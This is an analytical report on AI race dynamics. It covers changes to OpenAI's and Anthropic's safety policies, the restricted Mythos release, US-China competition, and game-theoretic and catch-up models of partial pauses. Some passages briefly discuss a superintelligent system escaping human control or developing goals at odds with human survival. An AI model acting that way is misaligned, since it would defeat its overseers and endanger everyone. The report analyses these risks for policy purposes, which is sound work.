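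The reasoning makes sense for a single company. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's unprotected model, blocking the same requests on OpenAI's model stops fewer attackers. But one careless developer could then lead every company that reasons this way to loosen its safeguards. The requirement to stay more protective limits the damage, though OpenAI's safeguards could still fall close to the level of the worst developer's. The clause shows that OpenAI is willing to lower a safeguard in response to rivals, but not that it has done so. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

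Anthropic went further and dropped a promise to pause training. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, required it to pause if its models advanced faster than it could put the required safety measures in place, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, effective May 14, 2025, still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, no longer contained that commitment.

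Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The reason given is a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

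It replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two commitments in the table cover only models able to replace its own research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, while the third is not limited to such models.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
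| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their measures, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay when it is level with a competitor whose safety measures are weak, which is the most dangerous situation in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not committed to doing so.

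A treaty could trigger the policy's second commitment if its inspections gave Anthropic strong evidence of its competitors' safety measures. Anthropic would then have to delay if its own measures fell short of theirs. If the treaty later collapsed and the evidence stopped coming, that obligation might end too.

Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It dropped the promise because it expected competitors to race ahead, and did not claim that it had already lost the lead by keeping the promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed a similar concern that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

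Blaming competitors also makes a company look better than admitting that its promise was burdensome or badly designed. Anthropic did acknowledge design problems. It had found that fixing a list of controls in advance for future models was "overly rigid", and it could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It gave competition as the main reason for giving up the unilateral promise, but it might have rewritten parts of the policy even without rivals.

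The change also affected how much others could trust such promises. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that withdrawing the promise openly was more honest than breaking it silently. Still, the original promise lasted only about two years and five months, so a rival deciding whether to match another company's restraint now has reason to ask how long that restraint will last.

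### Mythos and the race to the top

The clearest contrary case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged in April 2026 to be too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. About 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (Askayo, 2026). Anthropic said that no company, including itself, yet had strong enough safeguards to release models of this class broadly.

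The restriction shows that a company in the middle of a race can hold back a product that customers would pay for. It was short, however. About two months later, on June 9, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic also had other products to sell, including Claude Opus 4.8, which it judged no more advanced than Mythos Preview, so it could sell that model without releasing its strongest system.

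Holding back is also easier for a company that is ahead. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the highest level of hacking danger on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI's test and Anthropic's judgment are not directly comparable, but if Astra was about as capable as Mythos, one company's restraint could have kept such abilities from other developers for only about four months.

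Amodei counts the Mythos delay as part of a "race to the top". He argues that a company that builds AI responsibly can raise the standard for the whole industry, and that others pay more attention if that company is at the frontier. On this view, Anthropic must compete hard to have influence. Amodei made this argument in October 2026 in reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei also cited Anthropic's strict filters against biological misuse and its support for a California safety law when such laws were unpopular. His argument draws on his view, given in the second part of his essay on pacing, that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI.

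Companies have copied one another's safety practices. After Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, other leading developers released their own. But companies can just as easily copy one another in weakening them. OpenAI added its competitor clause in 2025, and Anthropic made its own commitments conditional on what competitors do in 2026, though this doesn't prove that either company was imitating the other.

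Customers may not reward safety enough to sustain such a race. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors it expects the market to reward reliable and secure systems, but that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the computing power the company devoted to AI research.

Critics reply that a company cannot stay at the frontier without pushing it forward. Calvin's complaints included about $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei has conceded that being ahead speeds up the field. In a 2023 analysis, OpenAI similarly predicted that GPT-4 would affect other countries mainly by raising demand for competitors' products there. The race to the top therefore helps only if rivals adopt a leader's safeguards quickly enough to offset how much the leader speeds up the field.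 Nobody has measured either effect well enough to compare them.

### What else could shorten testing?

A treaty would lengthen testing only if competition has shortened it. If executives prefer fast releases anyway, or if testing takes less time because tools have improved, a treaty would change less and its collapse would do less harm.

Better tools explain at least part of the change. Under its framework, OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and adds slower work by human experts when it judges this necessary. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations between users and the previous model, had the new model write the last reply in each, and labeled the results automatically. People would need far longer to do this. But companies may also adopt such tools because they are in a hurry. OpenAI was relying more on automated tests to speed up product development,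 according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025).

Companies also release models in smaller steps than they did in 2023. A company that launched eight models a year and spent three weeks testing each would do 24 weeks of testing a year, close to the six months OpenAI spent on GPT-4. Whether that is as safe depends on how much each model resembles the one before. AI that helps build its successors could further shorten the time between releases. CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic has warned investors that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

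Management's priorities also affect testing. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, left in 2024 after disagreeing with its leaders, who he thought had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Windows Central recalled the dispute in *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* when the Financial Times published its report. Leaders with those priorities might have cut testing even without a close competitor.

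Launch dates reveal little about any of this. If four companies each released a model every six weeks, on unrelated schedules, a given launch would still fall within three days of at least one rival's about 42% of the time. Internal records would be more useful, because what they show should differ depending on which explanation is right.

| If the cause is | Internal records should show |
|---|---|
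| A rival's launch | Staff drop planned tests or bring the date forward soon after news of the rival |
| Better tools | Staff complete as many tests as before in less time, whether or not a rival is close |
| Habit | Testing is just as short when no rival is about to launch |
| Management | Testing changes when leaders change, and differs between companies with the same rivals |

The most informative comparison would be between two similar models from the same company, each with a dated test plan. Suppose both plans allowed 20 days. The company tested one model in a quiet month and took 19 days. While it was testing the other, a rival unexpectedly released a better system, and the company finished in 12 days. Because the company, its leaders and its tools were the same both times, the rival's launch would probably account for about seven of the eight days cut from the plan. One pair could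 still mislead, so researchers would need many, along with records of which tests the company skipped. AI companies have these records but seldom publish test plans, so outsiders usually see only how long testing took, not how long it was meant to take.

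## Would the United States and China race if nobody tried to stop them?

By late 2026, the US and Chinese governments were competing hard over AI and neither would agree to slow down, but there is much less evidence that either was racing to superintelligence. Private companies, especially American ones, came closer to doing that. Supporters of a pause treaty often say that the two countries will end up in an arms race without one. A failed attempt at a treaty would do little further harm if they are right, but it could help start a race that would not otherwise have happened if they are wrong.

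### What the two governments say and spend

President Trump describes AI as a contest that somebody will win. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he said he worried about ceding America's edge to China, and that winning would itself help with the technology's risks. 1news.az's *Белый дом* reports on a White House statement that lists more than 90 federal measures for winning the race. The statement also mentions over $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a program that uses AI to speed up work in science, medicine, energy and manufacturing.

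American official language has become a poor guide to American aims. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, defines the new term as existing law defines AI. An official who talks about leading the world in superintelligence may therefore only mean that American companies make good AI software.

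China's stated aims are mostly economic. Its government wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value to other industries, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025). State support includes an $8.2 billion fund for start-ups and a national network that pools computing power. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes a strategy built on cheap, exportable models that anyone can download. The latest five-year plan gives the central government more control over where companies build data centers.

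China still takes the competition seriously. The same plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", as quoted in the defense and strategy publication War on the Rocks (2026). In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

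Private investment in AI is far larger than these public programs. RAND puts OpenAI's Stargate data-center project at between $100 billion and $500 billion. Even the lower figure is about 20 times the Genesis Mission and 12 times China's start-up fund. The comparison is rough, since both governments also spend on AI in other ways, but it shows that private investors are the main funders of frontier AI.

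### Chips and weapons

The United States bars China from buying the most advanced AI chips. The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that American officials accuse China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, and that China replies that the United States wants a monopoly. RAND found that the chip restrictions force Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now and preparing for further sanctions. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has pushed the country to build chips and models without foreign suppliers.

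Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a country is racing if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country would avoid slowing its own developers and would try to slow its rival's, so one would expect it to impose export controls. The United States has imposed them but has repeatedly loosened them, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing. A government that expected a lead of a few months to settle who rules the world would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help it catch up.

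Both armed forces are also adopting AI for jobs including analyzing intelligence, recommending targets and steering vehicles. War on the Rocks reports that in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* reports that experts from both countries also worry about automated defenses. One side's system might respond to suspicious activity, and the other side might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before any official had worked out what happened.

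This military competition resembles an ordinary arms race and does not depend on superintelligence. Much of it would continue during a pause in frontier development, because armies could keep installing the models they already have. The two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they have not agreed to any limits.

### Is either government racing to superintelligence?

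In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought the United States and China would not race even if nobody tried to stop them. Governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers let anyone download many of the best models. States in a race would have invested more and guarded their researchers and models.

Some of this still held in late 2026. China was promoting downloadable models, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted more American ones to compete with them. This policy makes sense if the aim is to have foreign customers depend on your technology, but it would be strange for anyone who expected the best model to bring world domination.

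Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government's plans suggest. DeepSeek wants to be a "driving force" in developing AGI, and Zhipu plans to spend the proceeds of a stock-market listing on the same goal, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu also wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not what might come after it. This is one person's view, but it fits what Chinese engineers told Mint. They said they trailed American laboratories by months or more, and some thought an existential threat was a long way off.

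China's restraint has two possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, points to scarce computing power. Companies without enough chips to have AI build better AI naturally see that feedback loop as distant. If he is right, China's restraint could end when its chip shortage does. Alternatively, Chinese officials may prefer AI in factories and hospitals to a superintelligence they might not control, in which case extra chips would mostly go to those uses. The public evidence fits both explanations. If the chip shortage is the reason, though, doing nothing might bring a few calm years and then a race.

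Ignorance of the danger is a less likely explanation. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down.

The American government has left frontier AI development to companies. Its Genesis Mission applies AI to science and industry, whereas the Manhattan-style program that a commission recommended to Congress in 2024 would have tried to build AGI. Katzke and Futerman judged in December 2024 that most American politicians wanted to keep a general lead in technology, which does not require racing to superintelligence. But a state that refuses to slow its companies may look to Beijing much like one that is racing, especially when those companies say they are close to recursive self-improvement.

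### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out four assumptions behind the case for it: developers can build AGI soon; whoever controls it while rivals do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else; a country's safety depends on who gets that advantage; and some rival is already racing or soon will be. The case depends on all four, so someone who doubts that China is racing has much less reason to want the United States to race.

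The best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays reportedly had readers in Washington. He wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He fears that an authoritarian government with superintelligence could watch and manipulate people so thoroughly that nobody could ever remove it, and then extend its rule abroad. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable, though they disagree with almost everything else in his plan.

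Advocates also expect racing to help with safety. Like Belrose, they think researchers need advanced systems to experiment on, and they add that AI may eventually do some of the research. Aschenbrenner says a country with a comfortable lead could "cash in" part of it by spending extra time on safety. Amodei makes a similar argument for keeping the democracies far ahead. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this point, because its leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger.

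However, a lead only improves safety if the leader uses it for that purpose, and a government that never feels far enough ahead never will. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". Chinese models had trailed American ones in evaluations throughout the previous year, yet people kept describing China as catching up.

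### Why the same assumptions count against racing

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumptions and try to show that they lead to the opposite conclusion. They argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it arrived as a sudden leap, because rivals could match gradual progress. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, or a defeated rival could still destroy the winner's cities.

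But a technology like that would alarm a rival long before it was finished. China could see an American project as a threat to its existence and attack the data centers or chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles, hoping the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons China might not attack. It might not understand what is at stake, but the case for racing assumes that it does. The project might stay secret, which is implausible at the scale required. Or China might expect to win, which would mean a close race that the United States could lose.

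Winning the race could destroy the American democracy it was supposed to protect. A system that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat those of the United States if it escaped control, and a sudden leap in capability would leave little time to develop controls. If the controls worked, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the voters as over China.

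The prediction of war is the most doubtful part. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, that cyberattacks might not work, and that neither nuclear power would lightly attack the other over research that seems harmless. They still list war as one of three dangers, along with losing the race and losing control of the technology. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a shift in the balance of power. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could go to war expecting to win. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the two countries might fight over even without an AI race.

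Katzke and Futerman's argument is also unlikely to persuade a government that is confident it could control a superintelligence and prevent an attack. Such a government would rather win the race than have both sides hold back, which turns the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would let a country dominate its rivals. If each generation of AI is only somewhat better than the last, a country may need to be many generations ahead to dominate, and leads of that size are hard to keep. Followers can train their models on the answers of a leader's model, or steal the model. AI companies reach about level two or three on a common five-level scale of security, where the top level would stop the best-resourced governments. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, which take time to build however good the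 software is. Recursive self-improvement could create a large lead quickly, but it would also make it more likely that no human controlled the resulting AI.

They show how these doubts change one country's payoffs.

| Result | As advocates of racing see it | With the dangers of a race added | With doubts about the prize added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
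| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They conclude from the last column that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But even in that column, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Their conclusion therefore depends on another premise, which they also defend, that a country makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself.

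They warn against taking the numbers literally, but the numbers give a sense of how much more likely the rival's restraint would have to become. Suppose a rival would hold back 30% of the time even if it faced a racing country. Racing is then worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6. Holding back is worth more only if it raises the rival's chance of restraint above 53%. That is a lot to expect from one country's good example, so they also want inspections, cooperation and perhaps deterrence.

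These sources share authors, so the sources' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worked with Rendall on the 2026 paper about three dangers, and Dung is one of Roussel's co-authors.

### When would each country pause by itself?

The model by Roussel and colleagues can be used to calculate how bad losing control would have to be before two self-interested states held back. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The harm from losing control is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1, so a harm of 4 means that losing control is four times as bad as a safe win is good. Luck plays a larger part in deciding the winner when technological uncertainty is higher.

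Pausing makes a state's own victory completely safe. Racing adds 0.15 to its capability but gives its victory a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe for both. If *d* is a state's capability minus its rival's after any such boost, and *u* is the uncertainty, its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d* ÷ *u*)).

Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low, at 0.1. The next table gives one state's expected payoff, calculated from the paper's formulas, for three degrees of harm from losing control.

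| Result | Cost 1 | Cost 4 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races while the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| It pauses while the rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |

Suppose a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe −4. If both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.50. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time, but a 15% risk of catastrophe cuts the value of winning to 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25. Racing alone is therefore worth only 0.20, so a state does better to pause if its rival pauses. If its rival races, a state that pauses wins 18% of the time and still faces most of the danger. It does better to race too, which gives it −0.18 rather than −0.31.

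This is a trust dilemma, so an agreement could change whether the two states race. With these payoffs, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 31% likely to pause. A treaty with decent inspections could raise both states' estimates above that threshold, but a treaty whose failure made them more suspicious of each other could lower their estimates below it.

If the cost is 10, each state does better to pause whatever the other does, though only slightly better if the other races. Both would therefore pause without a treaty, and would still pause if a treaty collapsed. If the cost is 1, each does better to race whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a treaty would have to make cheating unattractive.

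The boundaries between these situations move a long way when the other variables change.

| Situation | Both race if the cost is below | Both pause without a treaty if the cost is above | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| States level, winner takes everything, uncertainty 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 | Trust dilemma |
| The same, but the winner's advantage is 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 | Trust dilemma |
| The same as the first, but uncertainty is 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | Trust dilemma |
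| The same as the first, but one state leads by 0.2 | 1.4 | 3.6 | The follower races alone |

Doubts about what the winner would gain, like those of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, make voluntary restraint easier, but technological uncertainty has a much larger effect. Doubling that uncertainty lowers the chance that a state racing alone wins from 82% to 68%, so uncertainty discourages risk-taking here, as it does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

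With a lead of 0.2 and a cost of 3, the leader pauses whatever the follower does. The follower races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Reassurance wouldn't help, because the follower already knows that the leader is pausing. An agreement would have to offer the follower something for pausing or threaten it with a penalty for racing.

The model can't show which of these situations the United States and China are in, because nobody knows how to convert a lead of several months into a number like 0.2. A state that "pauses" in the model can also still win, so its pause is closer to pacing. In a complete halt neither side would win, and the 0.50 for a mutual pause would be replaced by the value each government places on the status quo. A government content with today's balance of power would gain from that change, but one that thought it was falling behind might not.

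Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite warnings from scientists, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the international summit at Bletchley Park. But Trump withdrew Biden's measures soon after returning to office. In September 2026 he dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Xi spoke of a possible "loss of control" that June, but his government also refused to slow down, so neither leader is behaving as though the cost were near 10.

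### Does talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI as a race was risky even if nobody was racing yet. It could help start a race, make conflict more likely, and encourage developers to cut corners. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that neither China's public statements nor the evidence on its investments shows it pursuing a race to AGI. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

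Talk of a race could cause one in two ways. First, it gives politicians a reason to reject rules at home. When Democrats asked for legislation on AI safeguards in September 2026, the speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, replied that rushing it would mean the United States "will lose the race to China". Second, it could convince Chinese leaders that the United States means to dominate them, which would give them a reason to speed up even if they had not planned to.

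Each side already suspects the other's motives for urging caution. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that Chinese officials see calls for a slowdown as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance". Kat Cammack, a Republican congresswoman, says Beijing would be glad to see Americans frightened into slowing down. When each government treats the other's safety concerns as a trick, even a sincere proposal to pause can look like an attempt to gain an advantage.

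Some of those who talk about a race profit from it. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they advise and gain from looser rules. China also has an interest in criticizing talk of a race. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who urge the United States to stop thinking of AI as a contest with a single winner. China is behind and short of chips, so it would benefit if the United States took that advice.

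The counterargument is that the rivalry is real, whatever people call it. China's security minister sees AI as a battleground without any prompting from American lobbyists. Xi has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally, and describing the rivalry differently would not give him the chips that the United States withholds. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, says of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", and he thinks the United States would hand China victory if it slowed down.

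There is strong evidence that the United States and China are rivals over industry, influence and military power, but only weak evidence that China's government is racing to superintelligence. Talk of a race makes it easy to confuse the two. Nobody knows how much that talk has changed Chinese policy. Showing an effect would require internal Chinese documents, or a policy change that came soon after an American statement and had no other explanation. American export controls on chips have probably had more effect than any speech, because they gave China a practical reason to stop depending on American technology. If the United States softened its language but kept the controls, Chinese policy might therefore change little.

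### When doing nothing leads to a race

Without any attempt to stop them, the United States and China are most likely to race if both governments come to believe that the first superintelligence will dominate the world and that they could probably control it. If the two countries are also nearly tied, and developers know how to build it, each will race even if it is sure that the other would pause. If they fear the technology more than that, but not enough to pause alone, the outcome depends on what each believes about the other. A government that hears its rival talk about winning, and sees it help its own companies go faster, may then race only because it expects a race.

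Doing nothing might not lead to a race if leaders in both countries are frightened enough to hold back on their own, if the gains from AI look easy to share, or if nobody knows how to build superintelligence. A large American lead could also prevent a race between the governments for a time, since China might prefer to compete over factories and exports. That lead would not slow the American companies, which would still be competing with each other.

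Late 2026 looks most like this last case, with governments competing over AI in general and companies racing at the frontier. That could change if China found enough chips, or if an American company showed that its AI was rapidly improving itself. Chinese leaders might then stop thinking of superintelligence as a distant problem. The change would be fairly visible, because a government that had started to race would probably gather its best chips and researchers into one project, stop its companies from giving away their strongest models, and make it hard for those researchers to leave the country.

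## What happens if only some companies or countries slow down?

Neither the American nor the Chinese government would agree to slow down in late 2026, so a pause that began soon would probably cover only one country and its allies, or a few companies, while everyone else kept going. Critics expect this to be worse than an ordinary race, because careful developers would stop and careless ones would take over the frontier. That could happen only if developers outside the pause were able to reach the frontier without the leader's help and before the leader resumed.

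### Why a partial pause might backfire

Nora Belrose made the best-known version of this argument in 2023. She expected researchers and investment to move to countries outside a pause, and illegal laboratories to appear in the countries that joined it. In a list that *Pause For Thought* reprints, she predicted that these laboratories would rent computing power abroad to avoid detection and care less about safety than legal ones. She also thought researchers could work remotely for foreign projects, and that pausing countries would be somewhat tempted to go to war before the others got too far ahead.

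Even if no companies relocated, a badly enforced pause would favor reckless companies. The companies that worry most about safety are the most likely to obey, so they would lose their lead to less careful rivals that kept working.

Supporters of pausing reply that a careful leader may be able to use its lead for a surgical pause just before AI becomes dangerous. David Manheim also wants members to restrict chip exports to countries that neither cooperate nor regulate their own developers. Followers may also slow down when the leader does, because they have less to copy. Belrose herself assumed that progress outside a pause would continue somewhat more slowly, and much of the disagreement is about how much more slowly.

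### How much does China borrow?

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that even a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. If both figures are right, Chinese companies have made up roughly half or more of their disadvantage by means other than chips.

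Much of Chinese companies' progress in AI probably comes from following American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who rides behind another to avoid the wind. They train on the answers of American models (distillation) and adopt efficiency improvements that American laboratories have already proved. They also buy similar training data more cheaply, read researchers' blog posts, and benefit from espionage. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages.

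If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have no new American models to learn from for about that long, so the gap might hardly change. Such a delay would not count as pacing, since the American companies would keep improving their models in private. Limits on computing power or on automated AI research would slow them down, and ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose part of its lead under those limits, but probably not all of it. One reason is that each improvement takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its computing power falls behind less than one might expect.

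Export controls could protect more of the lead, but the United States does not fully control the supply of chips. Chinese companies can rent advanced American chips from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. China can also retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, and American data centers use many Chinese components.

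### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

Gan turned this dependence into an equation. The follower's speed is the sum of its own research and diffusion from the leader. If *B* is the follower's capability and *L* is the leader's, then

speed of *B* = *a* × e^(*γt*) × *φ*(*B*) ÷ *φ*(0) + *δ* × (*L* − *B*).

Everything before the plus sign is the follower's own research. It starts at speed *a* and grows over time *t* at rate *γ*, as the follower adds chips. The function *φ* is the speedup from using AI in AI research, which reaches ten times by the end of the period Gan models. The last term is diffusion, which closes a fixed share *δ* of the gap each month. It shrinks as the follower approaches the leader, because there is less left to copy, and stops if the follower moves ahead.

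In Gan's main case, the follower is six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. A simpler version, in which the follower's own research never speeds up, shows why catching up takes longer than six months. The next table uses Gan's formula for that version, with an initial gap of 100 points and diffusion supplying 80% of progress at the start.

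| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left | Own research, points per month | Diffusion, points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

At its initial speed of 16.7 points a month, the follower would close the gap in six months. But after six months it has slowed to 7.5 points a month, and almost a third of the gap remains.

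In Gan's main case, the leader can stop for twice as long as its lead before a rival pulls ahead. This makes one common rule of thumb too strict. Qian quotes Amodei's warning that Chinese projects "will pull ahead" if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

A leader that slows down without stopping can keep its lead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the simple version, if the leader slowed from 16.7 points a month to 10, the gap would shrink toward 50 points and stay there. The follower could then catch up in about eight months if the leader stopped. In the full model, a leader that normally spends half of its computing power on capability research can stay ahead by spending less than 1%, though at that level it has no time left to respond to a surprise.

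Gan's follower does not react to the pause, so the model leaves out the exodus that Belrose feared. Suppose researchers and money left the pausing country and doubled the speed of the follower's own research. In the simple version of the model, the follower would then catch up in about eight months rather than 12. That is a serious loss, but the leader could still pause for longer than its original lead. Doubling that speed with money alone would also be hard, because research speed in Gan's model grows only with the square root of computing power, so the follower would need four times as many chips.

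### Do these results hold for other leads?

The 81% comes from an illustrative calibration, not a measurement. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. In the simple version, with the same catch-up time, diffusion would supply 94% of the follower's initial progress if the lead were four months and 58% if it were eight.

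In the next table, the lead stays at six months while the follower's reliance on diffusion varies. The second column compares the follower's own research with the leader's at the same capability and date.

| Follower's initial progress from diffusion | Own research, relative to the leader's | Months to catch a stopped leader |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
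| None | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| None | 1.00 | 4.4 |

The leader can slow down for some time in every case, but it can do so for longer than its lead only if the follower depends on diffusion. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs less than six months to catch up, because both now have more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress. China is closer to the top of the table than the bottom, based on its shortage of chips and ChinaTalk's estimate of how much it borrows. It would move down if it obtained many more chips.

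A government can also gain time by slowing the follower. In the full model, halving diffusion, for example through better security at AI companies, would raise the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter instead, perhaps by restricting chips, would raise it to 13.5. Gan did not estimate what either policy would cost.

### Safety rules that raise global risk

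Staying ahead is only useful if it makes a catastrophe less likely. Gan compared several policies for the leader while the follower keeps racing. As in Gan's model of competing labs, the leader needs 18 months at full speed to build AI that surpasses human scientists. The leader's systems carry the same assumed 75% chance of catastrophe, and the follower's systems raise the global chance to 80%.

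A compute floor fixes the shares of computing power that go to capability research and safety research, and leaves the rest for customers. The floors in the table give safety research 25%, compared with 5% in the race, and give capability research much less than the usual 50%. A risk ceiling slows development whenever the monthly danger would exceed a limit. A model lag requires researchers to use an AI model that is several months old. The percentages from the leader and the follower may not add up exactly because of rounding.

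| Leader's policy | Global risk | From leader's systems | From follower's systems | Global risk if the follower's danger continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all computing power to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Compute floor, 5% to capability research | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
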